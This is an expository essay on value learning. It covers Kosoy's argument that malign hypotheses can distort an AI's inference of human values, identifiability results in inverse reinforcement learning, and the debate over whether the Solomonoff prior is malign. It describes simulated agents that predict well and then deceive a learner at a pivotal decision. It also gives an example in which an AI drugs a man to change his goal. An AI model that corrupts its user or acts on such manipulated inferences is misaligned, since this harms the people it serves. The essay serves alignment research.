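# Inferring human values from behaviour when malign hypotheses can distort the inference

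## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The system infers what people value from what they do and say, instead of having its designers write those values in by hand, and then acts on the result. In December 2021 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, argued that this approach has a flaw that more data cannot fix. A person's values never appear in the data, so an AI could settle on a hypothesis about the world that predicts everything the person does but gets their values wrong, and no later observation would count against it. She added that some of these wrong hypotheses contain an agent with its own goals, which would benefit if the AI believed them.

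She states all this in a few sentences of a comment thread, using terms from statistics and alignment theory that she did not need to explain to her readers there.

### Observables, hypotheses and updating

An observable is anything the AI receives as data, such as an action, a word or a button press. An unobservable is a quantity that never appears in the data, so the AI can only infer it. A future event can still be an observable. The AI doesn't know today what a woman will order for lunch tomorrow, but tomorrow it will receive her order as data and can check its prediction. What she values in a lunch is unobservable. Even if she says she loves soup, the AI receives only her remark and still has to judge whether it is true.

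A hypothesis, in this setting, is a complete account of the world. It gives a probability to every possible run of observables, and it also fixes the unobservables, here the person's values. The AI weighs many hypotheses together. The prior is the weight it gives a hypothesis before any data come in, the likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data that did come in, and the posterior is the weight afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. For a hypothesis h and data D,

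P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) / Σ P(h′) × P(D | h′),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′ that the AI considers. The values that h assigns to the person appear nowhere in the formula. They can affect the posterior only by way of what h predicts.

Suppose an AI that plans meals considers just three hypotheses about the woman, and then watches her order soup.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of soup at each lunch | Posterior after 1 soup order | Posterior after 10 |
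|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes soup and orders what she likes | 50% | 90% | 78% | 83% |
| She likes salad and orders what she likes | 40% | 10% | 7% | almost 0 |
| She likes salad but orders soup to fit in with colleagues | 10% | 90% | 16% | 17% |

Ten orders almost rule out the hypothesis that she likes salad and orders what she likes. The odds of the hypothesis that she likes salad and copies her colleagues are still one to five relative to the true hypothesis, but its absolute probability has risen because the first hypothesis has lost almost all of its own. In practice the AI could learn more by watching her eat alone. Kosoy's argument concerns false hypotheses that make the same predictions as the true one about what she eats alone and about everything else the AI could ever observe.

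Steven Byrnes gives a standard reassurance about this procedure in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021), an introduction to her work for newcomers. If the true hypothesis is among those the AI considers (a condition learning theorists call realizability), updating leads the AI to trust it completely in the end. But updating cannot favour the true hypothesis over a rival that makes the same predictions.

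Few real systems keep a list of hypotheses and assign a probability to each. Kosoy told Byrnes that she makes no strong claims about what the algorithms are doing, but she thinks it is useful to require them to perform nearly as well as an ideal Bayesian learner.

### Value learning, IRL and protocols

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed a learner that considers many possible sets of values when it acts and gives more weight to the more probable ones. This description comes from the *Value Learning* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place.

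Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of techniques for inferring values from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well. In IRL, the machine observes behaviour and searches for a reward function that the behaviour would serve. To do this, it needs an assumption about how choices depend on rewards, for instance that people usually choose the highest-scoring option but sometimes make mistakes.

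A protocol specifies what the AI learns, from which data, and how it acts on what it has learned. One example is reward modelling, in which an AI learns a reward function from interaction with its user and then optimises that function, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Kosoy uses the word in the same sense in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), where she describes her own proposal as an alignment protocol "designed to reliably learn and act on the user's values". Her 2021 claim is about protocols, so it covers how the AI acts as well as how it learns.

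### The exchange with Wentworth

She made the claim on 20 December 2021, in a comment under John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020). Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had estimated in that post about a 10% chance that ordinary deep learning might produce an aligned AI with no special effort. He argued that a system that learns to predict the world would form a simple internal concept of human values, because good predictors tend to form such concepts. Later training on rough data about what people want could then, he thought, lead the system to use that concept.

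Wentworth had already granted that "predictive power alone is not sufficient to define human values". He pointed out that an accurate simulation of every molecule in a person's body would predict the person's behaviour, but one would still have to find the values somewhere in the simulation. Kosoy had a different worry, that the model could be false and none of its predictions would reveal this.

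In her first contribution to the thread, a review, she called the post "quite insightful and important, if somewhat too optimistic". She recast Wentworth's idea in terms of learning theory, arguing that plentiful observations of the world can reduce the number of labelled examples an AI needs to learn values, but not to zero. The AI still needs some data about values and some model that relates the data to the values, and that model is vulnerable to malign simulation hypotheses. A simulation hypothesis is the hypothesis that the AI's observations come from somebody else's simulation. It is malign when an agent within it shapes its output to steer the AI toward that agent's goals.

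Wentworth agreed in part, but he thought there were "good arguments that malign simulation issues will not be a big deal". He believed these had circulated less than the opposing arguments by historical accident, and he promised to write one up. He and Kosoy had also been using "IRL" differently. Wentworth meant methods that try to learn a utility function, a single scoring of all outcomes, and he doubted that human values have that form. Kosoy meant any method based on revealed preferences, which infers what people want from their choices. They agreed once they noticed the difference, and her argument does not depend on which sense is used.

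Wentworth then briefly explained why he was optimistic. He argued that an agent inside a hypothesis has only the influence that the prior gives it, and loses some of it whenever it departs from its best predictions. Kosoy agreed but was not reassured, because the agent could use all its influence on one irreversible act, such as having the AI modify itself into something openly malign.

She singled out value learning only at this point. In iterated distillation and amplification, an AI learns to reproduce the work of a person who has AI help. She thought protocols in this style could be defended by choosing a good prior and having the AI query the user whenever its hypotheses disagree in a major way. She thought value learning was in a worse position because of corruption, which is a change to the user or to the AI's input channels that means the data no longer reflect what the user values.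 For example, an AI that could pressure its user into pressing "approve" has to decide which presses to count as evidence of approval, and predicting every press correctly does not settle this. She concluded that protocols which infer unobservables from observables "fail", since a malign hypothesis pays no penalty for distorting that inference. Such a hypothesis could, for example, cast the user as a being with alien values who only acts human inside the simulation. Wentworth did not answer this last step in the thread.

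### The argument in premises

Kosoy did not number her premises. Written out, the argument needs five.

1. A person's values are unobservable.
2. Several hypotheses agree with the correct one on every observable and assign the person different values.
3. Some of these rivals are malign, and the AI's prior gives them a weight that is not negligible.
4. Data cannot lower the weight of these rivals relative to the correct hypothesis.
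5. The AI acts on the values it infers, and some of its actions are irreversible.

The conclusion is that a protocol that infers a person's values from observables and acts on them is not guaranteed to act on the person's real values, however much data it collects and however well it predicts. A hostile agent may have chosen the direction of its errors.

Premise 1 leaves open the possibility of giving an AI goals about things it cannot observe. Kosoy told Byrnes that she considers it important to understand how an agent's utility function can depend on unobservable quantities, and she has worked on that question. Premise 4 follows from premise 2 by Bayes' rule, as the lunch table illustrates, so anyone who rejects premise 4 must also reject either premise 2 or Bayesian updating.

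Premise 5 matters because a false belief would be less dangerous if the AI could recover from every mistake. Byrnes's introduction explains that a "trap" is an irreversibly bad action. Traps are worse when the timing of errors is unknown. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* points out that one can bound the number of errors certain learners make without knowing when they will come, so one may fall on a pivotal decision. That bound also assumes that the learner finds out the right answers as it goes, whereas nobody can directly show an AI the right answer about values.

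The conclusion here is weaker than Kosoy's word "fail", because the five premises do not show that every such AI will go wrong. Whether one does depends on how much weight the malign hypotheses have and on how the AI turns weights into actions. If it acts on the single most probable hypothesis, a malign one has to outweigh the correct one before it does harm. If it averages over hypotheses, a malign one with a small weight could change the decision by implying enormous stakes. Kosoy's word makes more sense given that she wants a protocol to come with a proof. In a reply to Byrnes, she compared such proofs to those of cryptography. Given the assumptions of the model, the proof covers every possible attack without anyone having to list them. By that standard, a protocol fails if even one attack cannot be ruled out, however bizarre it may look.

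Premise 3 is the most disputed. The best-known case for it is Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which builds on an argument by Paul Christiano. It concerns the Solomonoff prior, a prior over all computer programs that gives shorter programs more weight. The sceptical *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* says the argument "never made sense", while *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives it some credence but keeps "many reservations". On the other side, *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* holds that the Solomonoff part contributes little and that a more general argument can replace it. Kosoy similarly wrote, in her review of Wentworth's post, that the potential for malign hypotheses exists in any learning system. Whether the problem is this general matters because, if it came only from the Solomonoff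 prior, which no physical computer can calculate, a designer could hope to avoid it by building a more ordinary system.

### Two claims it resembles

People often say human values are hard to learn because they are complicated and people act on them inconsistently. This is a claim about sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs, so more or better data would help. Kosoy accepted that Wentworth's approach might reduce that number, but denied that this protects against malign hypotheses.

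Another problem arises when the learner never considers the right hypothesis. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studied robots that learn from people's physical corrections, and found that a robot can go wrong when what the person wants is outside the set of objectives the robot considers. Even methods that track uncertainty fail in this case, because they compare the hypotheses with each other without checking whether any of them is right. The natural solution is to add more hypotheses. In Kosoy's argument, however, the correct hypothesis may already be in the set, and adding more could increase the number of malign ones.

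Kosoy's scenario also differs from the claim that the AI itself has bad goals. The AI can sincerely try to give its user what the user values and still do harm because it is wrong about what those values are. The scenario requires neither a misspecified reward signal nor a hidden optimiser, both of which *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists among the ways alignment can break down.

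The separation is less clean than it sounds. Byrnes wrote that the Bayesian picture seems to leave no room for inner misalignment, his term for a system that tries to do something other than maximise the objective its designers set. Kosoy answered that it does occur there, "as the possibility of malign hypotheses in the prior". In her view, the unintended goal belongs to an agent inside one of the AI's hypotheses about the world, so an engineer who inspected only the AI's own goal could miss it.

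## Why behaviour alone does not settle what someone values

Premise 2 of Kosoy's argument does not depend on an attacker. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning met the same difficulty two decades before she wrote, in cases with only a rational person and an accurate record of that person's actions.

Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell acknowledged in the 2000 paper that formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every action optimal. Even an observer who watched a man all his life, and knew he was perfectly rational, could not rule out that he values nothing. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives another example. If the man has a single best action in each situation, any positive reward for that action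 and zero for all the others will explain what he does, so the observer cannot tell a faint preference from an overwhelming one.

To narrow down the rewards that fit the observed behaviour, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the one that most sharply separates that behaviour from its alternatives. This excludes the zero reward, but the rule is the designers' choice rather than something inferred from the behaviour. The method also assumes that people act optimally, which they don't.

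### Planners and rewards

What a person does depends on both what they value and how they turn those values into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats these as two separate unknowns. In the paper's set-up, a policy, π, gives the person's action in every situation. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mental limits. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's policy if p(R) = π.

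An AI that knows a person's policy π exactly can predict what they would do in any situation, so it has nothing more to learn by watching them. Even so, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove this for π, it is enough to take a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Every reward function is therefore compatible with everything the person does.

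Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, so a helper that relies on it could serve the person very badly. The regret of a helper's policy is how far it falls short of the best policy for the person's real reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, its regret on some reward function is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have on any reward function. The person's behaviour cannot rule out that this function is their real reward.

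Results of this kind are common in learning theory and usually do little harm. Nobody can learn anything if all explanations count equally, so learners give more weight to simple ones, a policy known as Occam's razor. Surprisingly, the razor does not seem to help in the paper's case, because some absurd explanations are very simple. For example, three planner-reward pairs fit the behaviour of a man who always picks tea over coffee.

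| How he turns values into choices | What he values | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly: he takes the action with the highest score | 1 point for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | Let him have tea, and never correct anything he does |
| His values make no difference to his choices | 0 points for everything | Anything at all |
| Perversely: he takes the action with the lowest score | −1 point for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | Keep him away from tea and give him coffee |

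All three hypotheses predict that the man will choose tea every time. The first leads to sensible advice about drinks, but it is no better than the other two as an account of him. If he scalds his tongue or leaves his umbrella on the train, this account implies that he wanted to, so a helper has no reason to warn him.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of a thing. Their argument starts from any compatible pair (p, R), including the one a sensible observer would endorse.

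1. The short instruction "apply p to R" produces the policy π. So K(π) is at most slightly larger than K(p, R).
2. Another short instruction turns π into a degenerate pair. For the first row of the table it is "score 1 if the action matches π and 0 otherwise, then take the highest score". So the complexity of the degenerate pair is at most slightly larger than K(π).

Together, these steps show that K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c, where c is a small constant. No compatible pair, however natural, can be simpler than the degenerate ones by more than c. The result assumes a programming language in which these instructions are short, since someone could contrive a language with a one-character name for the correct pair. Penalising computing time as well as length changes little, because the indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

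A similar trick yields a more disturbing rival account, in which the sign of the man's true reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back before using it. As a program, this is barely longer than the true account, and it produces identical behaviour. It keeps all the detail of the true account, including his particular biases, but implies that he hates everything he really loves.

The second half of the paper conjectures, with arguments but no proof, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A proper description of someone's biases has to include how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to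 contain such facts and classify them as errors. Judgements about what counts as an error vary between cultures, between people in one culture, and even within one person, depending on the order of the questions, so classifying errors seems to require information beyond the policy. The paper adds that people have searched for a simple theory of human rationality for a very long time without success, which is only suggestive.

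### Whether Occam's razor is enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also writes about AI alignment, replied that Occam's razor might suffice after all. He mainly disputed this conjecture, arguing that the simplest way to predict a person might use something like the person's values and a procedure for pursuing them, and that no one has shown otherwise. If so, the sensible pair is itself the short program, and a degenerate pair is the same program with a wrapper around it. The degenerate pair is then almost as simple, but so is any theory with an idle twist added, and a search for the simplest theory still selects the version without the twist.

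He also thought the argument proved too much. Physicists explain the history of the world by splitting it into laws and initial conditions, and they could also choose a silly split, such as one whose "law" just lists the whole history. If silly splits make the razor fail for values, they should make it fail for physics too.

One answer to Kokotajlo is statistical. A person's behaviour has a great many decompositions of similar complexity, say N of them, and without some reason to expect the right one to be simplest, the chance that it is comes to roughly 1/N. Kokotajlo fairly objected that a search for simplicity is not a random draw, but this doesn't explain why the simplest decomposition should be the correct one here. The other answer is that inferring values differs from doing physics. The world quite plausibly runs on simple laws that stay the same whatever the initial conditions, so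 a search for simple laws has something to find. It is much less plausible that a reward function in people's heads drives what they do. This moves the dispute to psychology, where it belongs, because Occam's razor can find the sensible decomposition only if brains are built somewhat like it. Kokotajlo himself thought that the razor was probably insufficient, but he denied that the paper had shown it.

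Kosoy's argument depends little on who is right, because Premise 2 requires only that the rivals exist, which both sides accept. They disagree about how much weight a simplicity prior gives the rivals. Such a prior typically halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit of program. If the reversed pair needs ten more bits than the true one, it starts with about a thousandth of the true pair's weight, and further observation of the person never reduces that ratio.

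An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows that a hypothesis with a small weight can still decide what an AI does. Suppose the AI can either leave a man alone or use propaganda or drugs to make him pursue a new goal that is very easy to satisfy. It gives 99% probability to the hypothesis that drugging him would force new behaviour on him without changing his values. It gives 1% to a twisted reward function on which he values the new goal once drugged. Both hypotheses correctly predict how he acts, drugged or not. He scores 0.5 out of 1 if left alone. If drugged, he scores 0.499 by his old values and 1 by the twisted ones. The expected score from drugging him is 0.99 × 0.499 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.504, which is higher than 0.5, so the AI drugs him. This is corruption in Kosoy's sense, and the AI chooses it while trying to give the man what he values.

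### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People regularly manage to judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about values and rationality that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. For example, assuming that people usually get somewhere near what they want would exclude the perverse tea drinker. Assuming that people care about some things more than others would exclude the indifferent one, and assuming that people make mistakes would exclude the man who wanted to scald his tongue.

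The behaviour cannot supply these assumptions because every compatible pair predicts the same behaviour. In terms of probability, to find out how well a reward R explains a policy π, the AI has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p).

Without P(p), the prior over planners, the sum cannot be calculated. An AI could read every psychology textbook and learn exactly which choices people call irrational, but this would only tell it more about what people say, and it would still need a reason to treat what they say as correct. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no set of facts about what is implies what ought to be.

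Assuming that people are rational isn't enough either, because different combinations of beliefs and values can explain the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out the odds from the cards. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants him to win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two reward functions are opposites, but under either one she acts rationally given her beliefs. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help in practice, but only because the observer already makes many normative assumptions about her.

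In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man, Karl, could work out what Karl believes, desires and means, a problem known as radical interpretation. Robert Williams later gave a puzzle that shows how little it takes to make sense of behaviour. On one interpretation, an agent has beliefs and desires only about a small bubble around herself. She acts on the world through what is inside the bubble, so the interpretation can rationalise everything she does. On this interpretation, when she posts a letter to her sister, she wants only for the letter to leave her hand. Under Lewis's principle of charity, the interpreter represents Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, and Williams likewise appeals to what it would be reasonable for the agent to believe and want. Both are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

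### If the model of choice is correct

Most IRL methods contain a normative assumption, usually that people choose noisily but lean towards better options. The Boltzmann-rational model formalises this by making the probability of action a in situation s proportional to exp(β × A(s, a)), where A(s, a) measures how far the action falls short of the best one, counting future consequences, and β is the person's reliability. If the observer knows β, this noise helps them infer how strong a preference is. For example, if a man takes tea nine times in ten, the observer can work out how much he prefers it, but if he always takes tea, they can tell only that he prefers it.

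Suppose that people did choose in this way. Cao and colleagues studied a closely related model and found, by a simple count, that the reward remains ambiguous. With ten situations and three actions in each, a reward function consists of 30 numbers. The probabilities of the actions in each situation must add up to 1, so perfect knowledge of the behaviour gives only 20 independent numbers. That leaves ten numbers free, one for each situation. Each represents how good it is to be in that situation, including everything that comes later, and any choice of the ten fits the behaviour. An observer therefore cannot tell how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from what it leads to.

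In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out exactly which changes to a reward function leave such behaviour unchanged. They allowed rewards to depend on the situation s, the action a and the next situation s′, and found two kinds of change.

The first is potential shaping. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, and replace R(s, a, s′) with

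R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the present worth of a point that arrives one step later. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 1,000 in a café and 0 everywhere else. Entering the café now earns an extra 900 points. Leaving it one step later costs 1,000, which is worth 900 at the time of entry, so the two cancel. The same happens along any route through any set of situations. The total changes only by an amount that depends on where the person started, and no choice of action can affect that.

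Skalse and his co-authors call the second change S′-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a woman can walk to work, which is worth 4 points to her, or take a bus that is on time half the time. One reward function gives her 10 points if the bus is on time and 0 if it is late, and another reverses these values. Either way the bus is worth 5 points on average, so both reward functions predict that she will take it equally often.

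Under the Boltzmann model, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when some combination of these two changes turns one into the other. If the person is perfectly optimal, the ambiguity is greater, because any reward function that keeps the same actions best will fit.

This often does no harm, because neither change affects how a reward function ranks policies, as long as the AI uses the reward in the environment where it learned it (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). But data from a perfectly optimal person determine only which policies are best. An AI that could not find one of those policies might then choose badly among the others.

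The protection disappears in a new environment. If the bus company raises punctuality to 90%, the bus is worth 9 points under the first reward function and 1 under the second. An AI that ran the buses for the woman's benefit would make them punctual under the first and late under the second. The café example fails in the same way if the discount factor becomes 0.89. Leaving is then worth only −890 at the time of entry, so each visit earns 10 points that have nothing to do with what anyone values, and this error grows without limit as Φ grows. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, and show that rewards that fitted the same behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart after even a very small change in the dynamics, or in the discount factor if actions matter in the environment.

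An AI that learns human values ends up in new environments almost by design. People want it to infer their values rather than just copy what they do, partly so that it can do things they can't. Its abilities then create options that nobody had when it was learning.

A second environment can also help identify the reward. Once the buses improve, the woman's own choices distinguish the two reward functions. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to fix the reward up to an added constant, provided their dynamics or discount factors differ sufficiently. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the reward stays ambiguous if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same function. However, the theorem relies on strong assumptions. The reward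 must be the same in both environments and depend only on the situation and the action, a restriction under which redistribution no longer arises. The observer must also know the discount factors and how the person turns rewards into choices. If the observer doesn't know the planner, Armstrong and Mindermann's rival explanations fit the behaviour in every environment, including the second.

### If the model of choice is slightly wrong

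No simple model of human choice is exactly right. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Jacob Steinhardt (2018) imagines an analyst who infers people's tastes from the drinks they buy. People want cold drinks on warm days, but the analyst's data do not include the temperature. The analyst may then attribute the effect to something else that varies with the weather, become less certain about everyone's tastes, or conclude that the drinks are closer in value than they are. More data of the same kind will not correct these errors, and the model may still predict purchases well. Steinhardt warns that a variable labelled "the utility function" may not be one.

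Skalse and Abate asked how wrong a model of choice can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. An AI that assumes Boltzmann choice will still identify the best policies if the person takes the best action more often than any other and has some chance of taking each of the rest. It will rank all policies correctly only if the person fits the Boltzmann model exactly, though it can be wrong about β. An AI that assumes perfectly optimal choice cannot tolerate any error in its model.

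Errors about the discount factor or the dynamics are worse, because however small they are, none of the three standard models can guarantee an inferred reward within 0.5 of the true one, and at that distance the two are nearly unrelated. People probably do not discount at a constant rate, as all three models assume. A large body of research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, meaning that they are most impatient over short delays.

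These results concern the worst case, and some of the worst cases are rather artificial. For example, Skalse and Abate prove that tiny errors in the observed policy can produce the largest possible error in the reward, but they note that the proof uses reward functions very close to zero, which few people are likely to have. They also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human choice led to large errors, but better models led to smaller ones. This is somewhat reassuring for an engineer who wants an AI to be right most of the time, but the worst case still matters for Kosoy's purposes because she wants a proof.

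## What makes a hypothesis malign and how it gains weight

A malign hypothesis contains an agent who has chosen the mistakes an AI would make if it believed the hypothesis. The perverse tea drinker is different. He is among the explanations of a man's behaviour only because the mathematics allows him, and an AI that believed in him would make mistakes that benefit nobody. Kosoy's third premise is that an AI's prior gives some malign hypotheses a weight that is not negligible, which is much harder to show than that they exist.

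### Why chosen errors are worse

Suppose a city plans its water supply with a faulty model that overestimates rainfall on some days and underestimates it on others. Over a year most of the errors cancel, and most of the rest fall on days when little depends on them. Another city buys its forecasts from a company that wants to build a dam for the city. The company earns the city's trust by forecasting every ordinary day correctly, then exaggerates the risk of drought in the week when the council votes on the dam. Although the company makes far fewer errors than the faulty model, it does more damage.

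The agent in a malign hypothesis is in the same position as the company. Averaging over many hypotheses gives a learner some protection against random errors, but little against errors that an agent has chosen to influence one decision. Unlike a faulty formula, the agent can also try to raise the weight of its own hypothesis by predicting well.

Undirected errors can still be dangerous. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, the AI drugged a man because of a distorted reward function that no agent had designed. But this happened only because the function favoured an outcome that the AI could easily bring about. An agent that chose the errors would look for ones that favour such outcomes.

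### The Solomonoff prior

The best-known case for premise 3 rests on the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 as a general method of predicting from past data. Choose a programming language. The prior probability of a string of data x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where |p| is the length of program p in bits, and the sum runs over every program, without superfluous bits at the end, whose output begins with x. Each program is a hypothesis about where the data come from, and each extra bit halves its weight. To predict what follows 0101, the learner compares M(01010) with M(01011). If the first is nine times the second, it expects a 0 with 90% probability.

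No computer can calculate M, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever produce the data. Theorists use it as an ideal, since it includes every pattern a computer could generate and favours the simple ones. The formula does not account for how long a program takes to run. It also depends on the choice of language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. For any two languages, this difference in length never exceeds a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large.

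### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that agents inside some of these programs could use the prior to influence whoever relied on it. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten later posts that develop or dispute the argument. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains it step by step, starting with a learner that has to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and their surroundings. Another simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the universe from its beginning and then finds the person in it. The prior doesn't penalise running time, so the third program may be the shortest, because the early universe was simpler to describe than the Earth is now. But that program also needs instructions for finding one keyboard in all of space and time, and these may be long.

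A fourth option is to simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. A roundabout program like this can be the shortest one. Xu imagines a version of Python in which a programmer must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program is then to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and add a command to run it. If the inventor had built safety features into the new language, nearly every short program would bypass them.

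The argument depends on there being short programs that contain agents. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, and it can produce very complex patterns. Programmers competing to write the shortest version have done it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu guesses that 8 more bytes could describe a starting pattern from which intelligent life would evolve, and 2 more a rule for reading data out of the grid, for a total of about 16 bytes. He widens this to a range of 10 to 1,000. The 8 bytes are the weakest part of the estimate, as he says he is no expert and nobody has found such a pattern. Still, he thinks a learner's data will contain at least a million bytes of information by the time it makes an important decision, so the agents' universe would take up only a tiny part of any program that fits the data.

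Some of these agents might study their own physics, find that it is very simple, and infer that a short program describes their universe. They could conclude that learners elsewhere who use something like the Solomonoff prior give weight to what happens in it. They could then work out where a short program would be most likely to read data from, and take control of those places. In the Game of Life, for example, a program can easily pick out a cell that was alive at the start.

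The agents next simulate other universes, look for learners that use the prior to make important decisions, and write out the data that such a learner would receive. If a learner's real data match, the program containing the agents has predicted everything correctly. When the learner faces a decision that the agents care about, they write different data. For instance, they might make the learner expect a disaster unless it builds a machine that serves their goals.

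Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then turns malign need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly. The program describes only a universe, whose inhabitants devise the plan to predict well and deceive later, so the program doesn't have to specify the change. The inhabitants would lose influence by making false predictions, but in Kosoy's version of the attack they don't need to make any. They can simulate a user who does everything the real user does but wants what the inhabitants want.

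### Counting the bits

To gain weight, the agents' program must compete with the true account of the data. That account is longer than the laws of physics alone, because it must also specify where in the universe the AI is and how the matter there corresponds to the numbers the AI receives. Kosoy calls these instructions bridge rules. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP, she pointed out that a camera's pixels are very hard to describe in terms of basic physics. Agents who want to be believed can write their output in something much easier to describe, such as electron spins. If this makes their hypothesis a hundred bits shorter, its weight increases by a factor of 2^100.

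The figures below are invented to show how the sum works.

| What the program has to settle | True account | Malign account |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of a universe | 300 bits (ours) | 200 bits (the agents') |
| Where to read the data and how | 400 bits | 50 bits |
| Whether the agents attempt this at all (1 chance in 1,000) | none | 10 bits |
| Which learner's data the agents write out | none | 300 bits |
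| Total | 700 bits | 560 bits |

The last row is included because the agents do not know which learner, if any, is reading their output, so they have to pick one at random. If they choose among 2^300 learners, they write out the right data with probability 2^(−300), which lowers their weight as much as 300 extra bits of program would. With these figures, the malign account is 140 bits shorter in total than the true one, so it starts with about 10^42 times the weight. If the agents choose among 2^500 learners instead, the malign account is 60 bits longer and starts with about 10^(−18) times the true account's weight.

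So the result depends on how few bits the agents need to pick out the right learner. The true account has to distinguish the AI's camera from every star and dust cloud in the universe. The agents can ignore the dust, because they gain only by influencing learners that make important decisions. They can also concentrate on learners whose programming language happens to make the agents' universe short to describe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a language, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these guesses give the agents an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

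Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that this saving does not require any agents. If agents can pick a world at random from the important and exploitable ones, a program can do the same without them. "These data come from an important, exploitable world" is a simpler hypothesis, they argue, than "these data come from agents who are imitating an important, exploitable world". Both hypotheses must also specify where in that world the data come from. The hypothesis with agents further assumes that they would devote resources to a scheme whose success they can never check, which does not follow from their being intelligent.

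This objection is strong if a short program can define "important and exploitable". Christiano's side can answer that one probably can't, because importance is hard to write as code, while a few simple rules may produce agents who work out for themselves which decisions are important. To settle this, someone would have to write the two programs or prove something about their lengths, and no one has done either. Cohen and Hutter add that Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the advanced AI that people end up building.

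The agents might also gain weight by running many simulations. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes a reply in which Wei Dai supposes that the agents' universe has the same laws as ours and differs only in how it began. The agents colonise it and run a trillion simulations of our world. The program doesn't have to describe their technology, because the technology develops from the starting conditions. Dai argues that each simulation then has about the same weight as the real world, so together they far outweigh it. But a program normally needs about 40 bits to single out one simulation among a trillion, which cancels the gain from having so many. The simulations outweigh the real world only if they occupy a larger share of their universe than the AI occupies of ours, or if they are in places that are easier to describe.

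### Doubts about the weight

The agents also need to know something about the learner they want to influence. Nostalgebraist's *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) doubts that they could. The agents live inside a program, so neither they nor anyone they simulate can calculate the Solomonoff prior. They can influence this ideal prior, but they cannot study it well enough to exploit that influence. They can study learners that use a practical substitute, but the designers of such a substitute will want answers soon and will favour fast programs. The agents' own universe is a slow program, full of galaxies that contribute nothing to the output, so the substitute gives it hardly any weight and the agents cannot influence the learner.

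The agents also face a timing problem, because a learner that gives them weight has to run their universe as one of its programs. Agents who simulate that learner are therefore also simulating themselves, with a delay. By the time their simulation reaches the moment when the learner reads from their universe, that moment is in their own past, so they can no longer change what they wrote.

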